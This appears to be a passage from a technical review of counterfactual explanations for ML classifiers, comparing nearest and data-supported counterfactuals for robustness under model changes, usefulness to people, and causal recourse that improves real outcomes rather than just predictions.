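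Even with this filter, between 2% and 11% of the counterfactuals on ten datasets counted as outliers. This is probably because the search starts from a counterfactual found by a simpler method and keeps it if nothing closer passes the filter. On three datasets, the share of outliers exactly matches that of one such method, which tries to change a single feature. Returning real training records instead gave between 0.4% and 7% outliers, so some of the remaining outliers reflect unusual people in the data. However, these records were much further away. On the Adult data, with each feature scaled by its median absolute deviation, their average distance was 2.18, compared with 0.43 for the new method.

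Abstention also leaves undecided cases for somebody to resolve, and accuracy figures can leave out this extra work. Zhang and colleagues expect it to require further analysis and usually a human expert. For a loan applicant in a gap, that expert would be a loan officer, who also has no comparable past borrowers to consult but can ask the applicant for information that the forest never received.

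## Whether data-supported counterfactuals survive a change of model

Replacing the classifier can test these views against each other. If a prediction in a gap is an accident of fitting, a second, equally accurate model should often predict a different class there. Where examples of the target class are dense, both models had to fit them, so they should mostly agree. So counterfactuals in dense regions should keep their class when the lender changes its model, while the nearest counterfactual should often lose it.

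Three rules fit the records of the lender whose past applicants all had savings equal to a year's income. The rule that penalizes savings gave the woman at (4, 4) a counterfactual at about (4.46, 3.69), but the other two rules reject her there. All three approve her at (7, 7), where a real borrower repaid. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when several models predict about equally well overall but disagree about individual cases.

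### Competing models of similar accuracy

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) compares two kinds of counterfactual. A "sparse" counterfactual is the nearest point in the target class, and a data-supported one is the nearest such point where the density of real data is above zero. Data support is a weaker requirement than plausibility, because the density may come from people of either class.

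They first ask what data support costs. Suppose an ideal generative model produces exactly the realistic inputs. If $c_S$ is the distance to the sparse counterfactual and $c_D$ the distance to the supported one, they derive

$$c_S\le c_D\le 2\,c_S .$$

The upper limit cannot hold for every classifier. In the lender's case, the realistic applicants are those with savings equal to income. The nearest approval for the applicant at (4, 4) is 0.55 away, but the nearest realistic one, just past (6, 6), is 2.83 away, about five times as far. The limit does hold if the classifier gives every unrealistic applicant the class of the closest realistic one, which is how the paper's formula evaluates it. The realistic point closest to the sparse counterfactual is then no further from it than the factual is, so that point is at most twice as far from the factual as the sparse counterfactual is. But such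 a classifier has no artifacts off the data manifold, and avoiding them is the main reason for wanting data support.

Their main bound concerns the smallest change $c^*(f,g)$ that satisfies two classifiers $f$ and $g$ at once, averaged over the people whom at least one of them refuses:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[c^*(f,g)\bigr]\ \le\ \alpha\,8^{1-\gamma}\bigl[A_f+A_g+\mathbb E\,\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert\bigr]^{\gamma}.$$

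$A_f$ and $A_g$ collect terms for each classifier's errors and for how far its scores fall below the boundary. The last term is the average difference between the two scores, so the bound rises as the classifiers disagree more about refused people. The bound relies on the assumption that a person's distance from approval is at most $\alpha s^\gamma$, where $s$ is her shortfall in score and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Someone who narrowly misses the boundary therefore cannot be far from a point that both classifiers approve.

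The bound limits the cost of satisfying both classifiers, but it does not imply that a counterfactual found with one will satisfy the other, or that data support makes this more likely. The argument for data support therefore depends on the experiments.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, the second with 8,291 complete records. They generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others whose error rates differed by no more than about five percentage points. Some of these models were the same type as the original, while others replaced a linear model with a random forest or the reverse. The sparse counterfactuals came from Growing Spheres and an integer-programming method for linear classifiers, and the data-supported ones came from a search through an autoencoder's codes.

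The autoencoder's counterfactuals survived most often in every comparison except the change from a forest to a linear model on HELOC, where they did slightly worse. But data support did not guarantee survival. When HELOC counterfactuals were moved from a linear model to a forest, the chart's scale runs only from 4% to 14%, so counterfactuals from all three methods nearly always failed. On Give Me Some Credit, the scales start at 50% or higher, so at least half survived.

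The supported counterfactuals also required larger changes from people. When Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how many percentiles each feature moved, the autoencoder's total shift and largest single shift were both greater on both datasets. Late payments illustrate why, since most people whom the classifier correctly approved had paid on time and the autoencoder's advice followed that pattern. The integer-programming method often left late payments unchanged because changing them would have moved the applicant further.

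The supported counterfactuals were therefore closer to the data and further from the factual than the sparse ones were, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped them survive.

### Whether distance predicts survival

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, examined whether longer changes survive better, as earlier work had suggested. In a linear model, which has one flat boundary, a longer change carries the applicant further past it. A neural network can have several boundaries, and moving away from one may bring the applicant closer to another. The three-neighbour classifier described earlier has the same problem on a single scale, because it approves only between 4.85 and 5.15. For an applicant at 4.5, a move to 5.14 is longer than a move to 5 but ends much closer to the boundary at 5.15.

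They trained a base network on each of six datasets, generated counterfactuals, and checked them on 100 retrained networks. In one set of runs they changed only the random seed, and in the other they kept the starting weights and removed a single training example. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that failed after a change of seed, followed by their average distance from the factual. The two nearest-point searches are approximate, which is why their distances differ.

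| Dataset | Nearest, squared distance | Nearest, widening attack | Autoencoder | Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% / 4.49 | 61% / 1.02 | 35% / 7.15 | 12% / 3.03 |
| Seizure | 77% / 8.23 | 94% / 1.36 | 11% / 13.66 | 16% / 3.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 49% / 0.06 | 9% / 0.08 | 6% / 1.07 | 0% / 0.22 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% / 0.54 | 12% / 0.31 | 1% / 2.62 | 2% / 0.50 |
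| HELOC | 61% / 0.11 | 11% / 0.32 | 15% / 1.35 | 0% / 1.79 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% / 2.65 | 24% / 0.75 | 20% / 4.24 | 11% / 2.78 |

Averaged over the datasets, 58% of the counterfactuals from the squared-distance search failed, against 35% for the widening attack and 15% for the autoencoder. Removing one training example invalidated 44% of the squared-distance counterfactuals and 7.5% of the autoencoder's. These figures support the view that counterfactuals near real data are more stable. The HELOC results are a reason not to rely on that view too heavily, since the widening attack failed slightly less often there than the autoencoder, and its changes were a quarter as long.

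A counterfactual's distance from the original input was a poor guide to whether it would survive a change of model. On Taiwanese credit, the squared-distance search produced counterfactuals more than three times as far away as the widening attack did, and they failed three times as often. When Black and colleagues predicted the failure rate from distance across all the methods, distance explained 17% of the variation on HELOC and at most 6% on the other datasets. Even so, the most stable counterfactuals were usually further away than the nearest ones, so some extra distance seems necessary but not sufficient.

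They propose two better signs of survival, high confidence in the target class and a score that changes slowly around the counterfactual. Stable Neighbor Search, the last column of the table, looks for both. It starts from an existing counterfactual (here one from the widening attack) and looks within a fixed radius for the point $x'$ that maximises

$$\int_0^1 \sigma(t\,x')\,dt ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's confidence in the target class. This is the average confidence along a straight line from the zero vector to $x'$. It is high only if the confidence rises early and stays high, and it is much cheaper to compute than the steepest slope near the point.

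The theorem behind the method assumes that retraining changes only the last layer of the network, and by a limited amount. Black and colleagues acknowledge that even then it bounds the change in the network's average gradient, not the chance that the counterfactual fails. They did not repeat their regression with confidence or smoothness in place of distance. The evidence for confidence and smoothness as signs is that searching for counterfactuals with them cut failures to 7% on average.

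This success complicates the case for data support, because Stable Neighbor Search has no term for density and still had fewer failures than the autoencoder on four of the six datasets. Its counterfactuals may have ended up near real data anyway, or they may lie in regions without data where all the retrained networks are confident in the same class, since ReLU networks can become more confident away from the data. The comparison covers only failure rates and distances, so it does not show which explanation is right.

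Most later methods consider a set of models instead of looking for signs of stability in one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists guarantees for random forests that account for randomness in retraining, and methods that keep a counterfactual valid for all model parameters within chosen limits. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines the set as the models a developer could have obtained with different data samples, random seeds or training settings. Each counterfactual must be plausible, and at least a chosen fraction of these models must assign it to the target class.

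Developers can estimate that fraction by training a few such models, but the estimate will be imprecise. If 20 models all approve a counterfactual, the true fraction could still be as low as 86%, since even at 86%, 20 out of 20 would approve about one time in twenty.

### Density and disagreement among seven classifiers

The prediction that models agree where data are dense gets a more direct test in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*. Its method, DensityFlow, trains a network to carry each factual along a continuous path into a dense part of the target class. To measure density, it trains a helper classifier on the real classes plus an extra class of uniform noise. If $z_{y^+}$ and $z_{\text{noise}}$ are the helper's scores for the target class and for noise, a perfectly trained helper gives

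$$z_{y^+}(x)-z_{\text{noise}}(x)=\log p(x\mid y^+)+\text{constant}.$$

The noise is equally common everywhere, so the helper can strongly favour the target class only where real examples of it are common. If the helper has reached its optimum, the result guarantees that the score tracks density, but not that a counterfactual will survive a change of model.

The tests used seven kinds of classifier, including nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a random forest, boosted trees and neural networks, on four artificial and four real datasets. For the real datasets, the table shows the average share of the seven classifiers that accepted each method's counterfactuals. Where there is a second figure, it is the average distance. The best rival is the competing method with the highest share.

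| Dataset | DensityFlow | Best rival | DensityFlow without density | DensityFlow without consulting the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% / 1.60 | 75.2% / 2.61 | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| COMPAS | 72.9% / 1.18 | 61.0% / 1.54 | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| HELOC | 75.7% / 1.81 | 76.5% / 1.64 | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| Blood | 66.2% / 1.53 | 50.9% / 1.55 | 49.5% | 53.1% |

DensityFlow outperformed the other methods on three of the four datasets, with shorter changes, which suggests that density helps in a way that distance alone does not. However, the full method queries the seven classifiers during training and is then tested on the same seven, so its main results show how well it performs on models it has already queried. The last column is closer to the situation of an applicant whose lender later adopts an unseen model. The shares there are lower, but still above those of the best competing method on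 the same three datasets.

Removing the density term lowered acceptance on all four datasets. The drop was clear on Blood, at 17 percentage points. On Adult and HELOC, the drops were 9 and 4 points, smaller than the standard deviations over five runs without the term (13 and 10 points), so chance could account for much of them.

The paper also plots density against disagreement, which it measures as the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. If two models give approval probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the measure is about 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two classes. On Adult, disagreement rose sharply as density fell, as the gap hypothesis predicts. On HELOC, the curve went up and down, although the densest points still had the least disagreement.

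Models can have low disagreement on this measure and still return different classes. Two models with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost zero disagreement, but one rejects the applicant and the other approves her. This happens where successful and unsuccessful borrowers are mixed together, even if there are many of them. It may be why acceptance exceeded 96% on the artificial datasets, which the seven classifiers predicted almost perfectly, but was at most 76% on three of the four real ones.

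### A guarantee for small updates

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, offer a guarantee of survival under model changes. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Their search requires the average probability of the target class to be at least $1-\delta$ and the variance of that probability across weights to be at most $\epsilon$. It also penalises points that are unlikely according to an autoencoder.

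Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution over weights to the new one, a standard measure of how much an update has changed it. The probability of the target class after the update is then at least

$$1-\delta-2\sqrt{D/2}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the counterfactual stays above 50% as long as $D$ is at most about 0.101. This limit is stricter than necessary, because the factor of 2 in front of the root isn't needed for a quantity between 0 and 1. Without that factor, $D$ could reach 0.405.

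A companion theorem limits the variance after the update to $\epsilon+6\sqrt{D/2}$, but it adds little. For the largest update in the paper's breast-cancer example, the second term alone is 0.093, while the first theorem already implies a variance of at most about 0.031 because it puts the average probability above 0.968.

In that example, Duell and Fan trained the network on 95% of the data and added the rest one percentage point at a time. They updated only the last layer, with a very small learning rate. $D$ never exceeded 0.0005, the bound stayed above 0.968, and the actual probability never fell below 0.997. They explain that the bound is useful only when updates change the model this little. At $D=0.45$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound falls to zero and rules nothing out.

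The guarantee therefore suits a lender that regularly makes small adjustments to one network. It does not cover a lender that switches from a network to a forest, because the two have no weights in common. Nobody can know $D$ when the applicant receives her advice, and the estimate of $D$ is only as accurate as the approximation of the two distributions. The search can also fail to meet its own requirements. On the breast-cancer data, 13% of its counterfactuals did not reach the target class even under the current model.

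The guarantee also does not depend on data support. Like averaging several networks, the variance limit excludes an artifact only if the networks disagree about it. If they all make the same mistake, the guarantee applies to the artifact as much as to any other point.

### A retrained model as a test for artifacts

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) test whether image counterfactuals survive a change of model. They train a second classifier, with different starting weights, to imitate the one they want to explain, then count how many of the changes that flip the original's prediction also flip the copy's. A change that exploits the original's particular weights should usually fail on the copy.

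On photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, only 20% of the flips from the explainer DiME carried over to another model, compared with 83% for DiDAE (the paper's own method) and 96.5% for SCE. A developer could reasonably discard most of DiME's flips as artifacts of one network.

The high scores are harder to interpret because SCE often flipped both networks by painting masks and textures that did not look like real faces. Bender and colleagues warn that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass their test. They therefore give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help correct a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, measured as the share of its remaining error that the correction removes. DiDAE's counterfactuals removed 35.5%. SCE's survived the change of model more often but removed 23.4%, in a single run.

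Credit models can share a mistake in the same way. All three of the lender's rules approve an applicant just past (6, 6), although that point lies in a gap in the training data. They agree because each puts its boundary halfway between the defaulters and the repayers. A rule that approves applicants when income plus savings exceeds 13 fits the records equally well but would refuse this one. If the lender only used methods that put the boundary halfway, this counterfactual would survive every retraining without any support from the data.

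A justified counterfactual can also fail. The supported advice for the applicant at (7, 2) in the three-tree forest is to raise her savings just above 6. Retraining might move that threshold to 6.2, and the new forest would then refuse her, even though the original forest approved every point on a short path from her new position to borrowers who repaid. Methods that search only supported regions but return the nearest point in them are especially prone to this failure.

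Suppose half of all counterfactuals are supported by the training data and half are artifacts of gaps in it, and that 85% of the supported ones and 40% of the artifacts survive one retraining. A counterfactual that survives then has a 68% probability of being supported, and one that fails has a 20% probability. Further retraining helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If 70% of the supported counterfactuals and a fifth of the artifacts survive in every model, the probability that a surviving counterfactual is supported can't exceed 78%, however many models are retrained. Varying the kind of model, as in the DensityFlow tests, should expose more shared mistakes than changing the random seed.

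None of these experiments checked which failed counterfactuals were connected to training data, so their results don't show how many failures came from artifacts and how many from slight shifts in the boundary. A developer can investigate a single case by moving the failed counterfactual a little further into the target class and testing it again. If the new model then assigns it to the target class, the boundary has probably only shifted slightly. If the new model assigns the whole area to another class, and no real example of the target class lies there, the original classification was probably an artifact.

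## Whether people are better served by data-supported counterfactuals

A counterfactual that remains valid after the model is retrained still has to be useful to its reader. Some readers want to know how the model behaves, and others want to know what to do.

### Learning how a model behaves

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared the two kinds of counterfactual in an online game called Alien Zoo. Players started with ten aliens and fed them for 12 rounds, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on the combination. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual choice that would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals. The other received only combinations that appeared in the model's training data, which Kuhl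 and colleagues expected to give players a better picture of how plants and growth were related.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for careless play or answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the data-supported group. The closest group ended with larger packs and was significantly ahead in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. However, the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game ($p=0.11$). The $p$-value of 0.012 for round 11 appears to lack the correction for multiple tests that the paper describes. Multiplying it by the 12 rounds gives 0.14, so only the difference in the final round is secure. The exclusions removed 16 players from the data-supported group and ten from the closest group, which may have made the remaining groups less comparable.

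The players with larger packs were no better at explaining what they had learned. When asked which of the five plants mattered, the closest group judged 2.85 correctly on average and the data-supported group 3.21, where guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the data-supported group did significantly better than guessing on this question. Both groups took about the same time to make their choices and found the explanations about equally helpful.

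Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes seem more natural to people, are easier to process and motivate players by showing how narrowly they missed. A simpler explanation is that growth depended on only three of the plants. The closest counterfactual never changes the irrelevant plants, whereas a training example may differ in them too. If that were the reason, players shown the closest counterfactuals should have been better at identifying the irrelevant plants, but they were not.

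The game almost certainly had no artifacts of this kind, because its model was a single decision tree, and every leaf of such a tree holds real training examples. This tree had at most 16 leaves for 10,922 examples. Kuhl and colleagues had thinned the data so that at most a third of the possible combinations appeared, and the closest counterfactual often matched no example exactly, but it still shared a leaf with real examples.

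The tree also determined how much the pack actually grew, so a player who followed a counterfactual always got the predicted result. The study suggests that restricting counterfactuals to training data can slow learning when there are no artifacts to avoid, but it does not test whether artifacts mislead people.

Later user studies mostly don't measure whether data-supported counterfactuals serve people better. According to *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), a survey of 100 studies on counterfactual methods found that 21% included user evaluations and only 7% used them to compare methods. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactual matched the choice based on closeness in 63.81% of cases. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual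 Explainability* (2024) comes closer, because its method draws counterfactuals from the data distribution, but its survey, which it calls exploratory, also asked people which explanations they preferred.

People's preference for an explanation is a poor measure of how much they learn from it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict an AI system's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident. These studies therefore neither confirm nor contradict the result from Alien Zoo.

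### Winning approval without becoming a better risk

The main danger for people who act on the advice is that they change the prediction without changing the real outcome. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call getting a better prediction acceptance and getting a better real outcome improvement. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but she is just as likely to be infected.

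Data support does not prevent this. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers with the same income, half of whom used a budgeting app. Of the 500 users, 450 repaid, compared with 150 of the 500 others. The app itself makes no difference to repayment. People with steady jobs are more likely to use it, and their jobs, which the lender does not record, enable them to repay. The lender approves any group in which at least 60% repaid, so it approves app users and refuses everyone else. It then advises a refused applicant to install the app.

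Her counterfactual matches 450 borrowers who repaid, nine times as many as defaulted, so any accurate model fitted to these records would approve it. But installing an app does not give her a steady job, so her chance of repaying remains 30%. If 100 people like her follow the advice and borrow, about 70 will default. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out that a density requirement only helps to verify that a counterfactual could be some observed person. It does not establish that this applicant can become one.

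### What happens when many people follow the advice

In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) examine how recourse affects a classifier's accuracy across the whole population. They consider two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as people who already had those features. In the defiant case, as with the budgeting app, their chances of repaying stay the same, even if they followed the advice in good faith.

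Let $m$ be the share of the population that moves from refusal to approval, $\rho$ the chance that these people would have repaid before the move, and $q$ their chance afterwards. The classifier was wrong to refuse a share $\rho$ of them, and is now wrong to approve a share $1-q$. The overall error rate therefore changes by

$$m\,\bigl[(1-q)-\rho\bigr].$$

The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where the best possible classifier is as likely to be wrong as right. In the compliant case $q$ is therefore 1/2, and in the defiant case it equals $\rho$. Because this classifier refuses only people with $\rho$ below 1/2, the error rate rises in both cases. Fokkema and colleagues prove this whenever the effort of changing features increases with distance.

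They illustrate the result with two overlapping groups of equal size. The classifier refuses half the population, and about 12% of those refused would have repaid. The table gives the error rate if everyone who is refused follows the advice. Its third row applies the formula above to a supported destination.

| Where refused people go | Chance of repaying afterwards | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| They stay where they are | 12% | 12% |
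| The boundary, compliant | 50% | 31% |
| A region where 95% repay, compliant | 95% | 9% |
| Anywhere, defiant | 12% | 50% |

Data-supported counterfactuals can therefore reduce errors if the features cause the outcome and nearly everybody at the destination repays. Here the share who repay has to exceed 88%, the rate at which the classifier was right to refuse these people. Fokkema and colleagues note that methods that consider only how common a point is may still choose one where people are about as likely to default as to repay. If these methods avoid raising the error rate, they do so "by luck, but not by design". In the defiant case, no destination reduces errors.

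A higher error rate does not always mean people are worse off. In the second row, of every 100 applicants, 50 follow the advice and receive loans, and 25 of them repay while 25 default. Without recourse, none of the 50 would have borrowed, and only about six could have repaid. Fokkema and colleagues treat a default as just as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. A lender might consider the default much worse, while some applicants might think the chance worth taking.

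In Fokkema and colleagues' experiments on census data, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 27% and 38% with the search by Wachter and colleagues, and to between 25% and 34% with Growing Spheres. There were exceptions, such as boosted trees, whose error rate fell from 15% to 5% with the search by Wachter and colleagues. All these experiments assumed the compliant case. The people in the data had not really changed, so Fokkema and colleagues could not observe their new outcomes and drew them from a second classifier's probabilities instead. For a counterfactual in a gap, those probabilities would also be guesses. None of the three search methods they tried required data support, so the experiments do not show how much it would have helped.

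A lender that expects applicants to follow its advice can also make its rule stricter. In the defiant case, its best strategy is to restore its original decisions. The same people would then get loans, but some would first have to install the app.

### Advice that aims at the real outcome

Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action $a$ that makes the real outcome likely to be good:

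$$\min_a\ \operatorname{cost}(a,x)\quad\text{such that}\quad P\bigl(Y^{\text{post}}=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a),\,x\bigr)\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

Here $Y^{\text{post}}$ is the person's outcome after the action, and $\gamma$ is the confidence she asks for. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that she actually makes the change, and her outcome can then differ from that of people who already had the feature. The lowest-cost action that meets the condition changes only causes of the outcome, so the method would not recommend cough drops or the app.

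König and colleagues tested it in ten runs, each with 200 simulated people whose causal relations they knew. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary nearest counterfactuals and the second for improvement-focused recourse with $\gamma=0.95$. Refitted models are other models trained on the same data.

| Setting | Good outcome afterwards | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
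|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 99% | 3.08 / 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% / 96% | 98% / 98% | 67% / 98% | 2.28 / 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% / 98% | 100% / 98% | 76% / 98% | 1.34 / 11.23 |
| Covid | 0% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 0.60 / 1.97 |

In the Covid setting, every nearest counterfactual remained valid after the model was refitted, but none led to a good outcome. Remaining valid when the model changes is therefore no evidence that the advice works. Even when all features were causes of the outcome, nearest counterfactuals helped only 41% of people, because they moved people only as far as the decision boundary.

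The zeros partly reflect the costs that König and colleagues assigned to each change. In the programming example, applicants can earn a degree, gain experience, or add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A unit of education or experience costs 5, while an extra GitHub contribution costs 0.0001, so a search for the lowest-cost way to be accepted will recommend adding contributions. The results show how badly acceptance and improvement can diverge, but not how often they do so in real lending.

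The method also requires causal knowledge that lenders rarely have. Its individual version needs a complete causal model. A version for groups of similar people needs only a diagram of which variables affect which, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of them. The budgeting app example violates this assumption, because having a steady job is unrecorded and affects both app use and repayment. Improvement-focused advice also needs data support, because the group version guarantees acceptance only if people end up where the model had training data. Elsewhere, the model may reject people who have improved.

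### How advice can undo itself

If enough people install the app, the lender's own records will show that having it is weak evidence that someone will repay. If 500 new users join and 30% of them repay, the group will contain 1,000 people, of whom 600, or exactly 60%, repaid. With any more such users, a refitted rule would refuse everyone who uses the app, including the original users with steady jobs.

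König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied this effect in simulations and in a college-admission setting based on real data. They refitted each model on a mixture of old records and records of people who had followed its advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80%. With improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate did not change in the college setting or in any of the simulations. The researchers had again made it easier to change an effect of the outcome than a cause.

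Advice to change a real cause can fail too. In one of their examples, the model rejects only job applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These applicants tend to be less capable of working independently, which the employer does not observe. If they earn degrees, they look like other graduates on paper but are less likely to be qualified. Among existing graduates with GitHub activity, 55% are qualified. Once the applicants who followed the advice make up a fifth of the mixture used to refit the model, the share falls to about 43%, and a model with a threshold of 50% rejects the whole group. Assumptions that include linear effects with additive noise rule out such cases for advice that changes only causes.

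### Applicants, auditors and developers

These results support advising applicants to change factors that cause repayment, in ways that make them similar to people who mostly repaid. The evidence comes from theory and simulated behaviour, and none of these studies followed real borrowers from the advice to repayment. What applicants want also matters. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that people generally find counterfactuals easier to act on than lists of important features, but that counterfactuals may be worse than such lists when they don't fit people's needs. For example, a higher-paid job might secure a loan but come with poorer health insurance.

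The main argument about auditors is the earlier one, that they need to see a model's faults. König and colleagues agree that contesting a decision requires explanations that are true to the model. Fokkema (2023) likewise accepts in *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* that counterfactuals can give useful insight into a model when nobody has to act on them. The Alien Zoo result is weak evidence for using the closest counterfactuals for this purpose, but its players were novices and its model had no pockets to find.

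The user study closest to a developer's task is in *ACTER* (2024), which explains agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Participants saw a simulated driver crash, along with counterfactuals that changed its earlier actions, but the counterfactuals did not help these non-experts diagnose and correct the failures. This result may not apply to professional developers, who might do better, or to loan decisions, which involve no sequence of actions. A more direct test would give developers and auditors a forest with a known pocket, show some the nearest counterfactuals and others the supported ones, and record how many in each group found the pocket.
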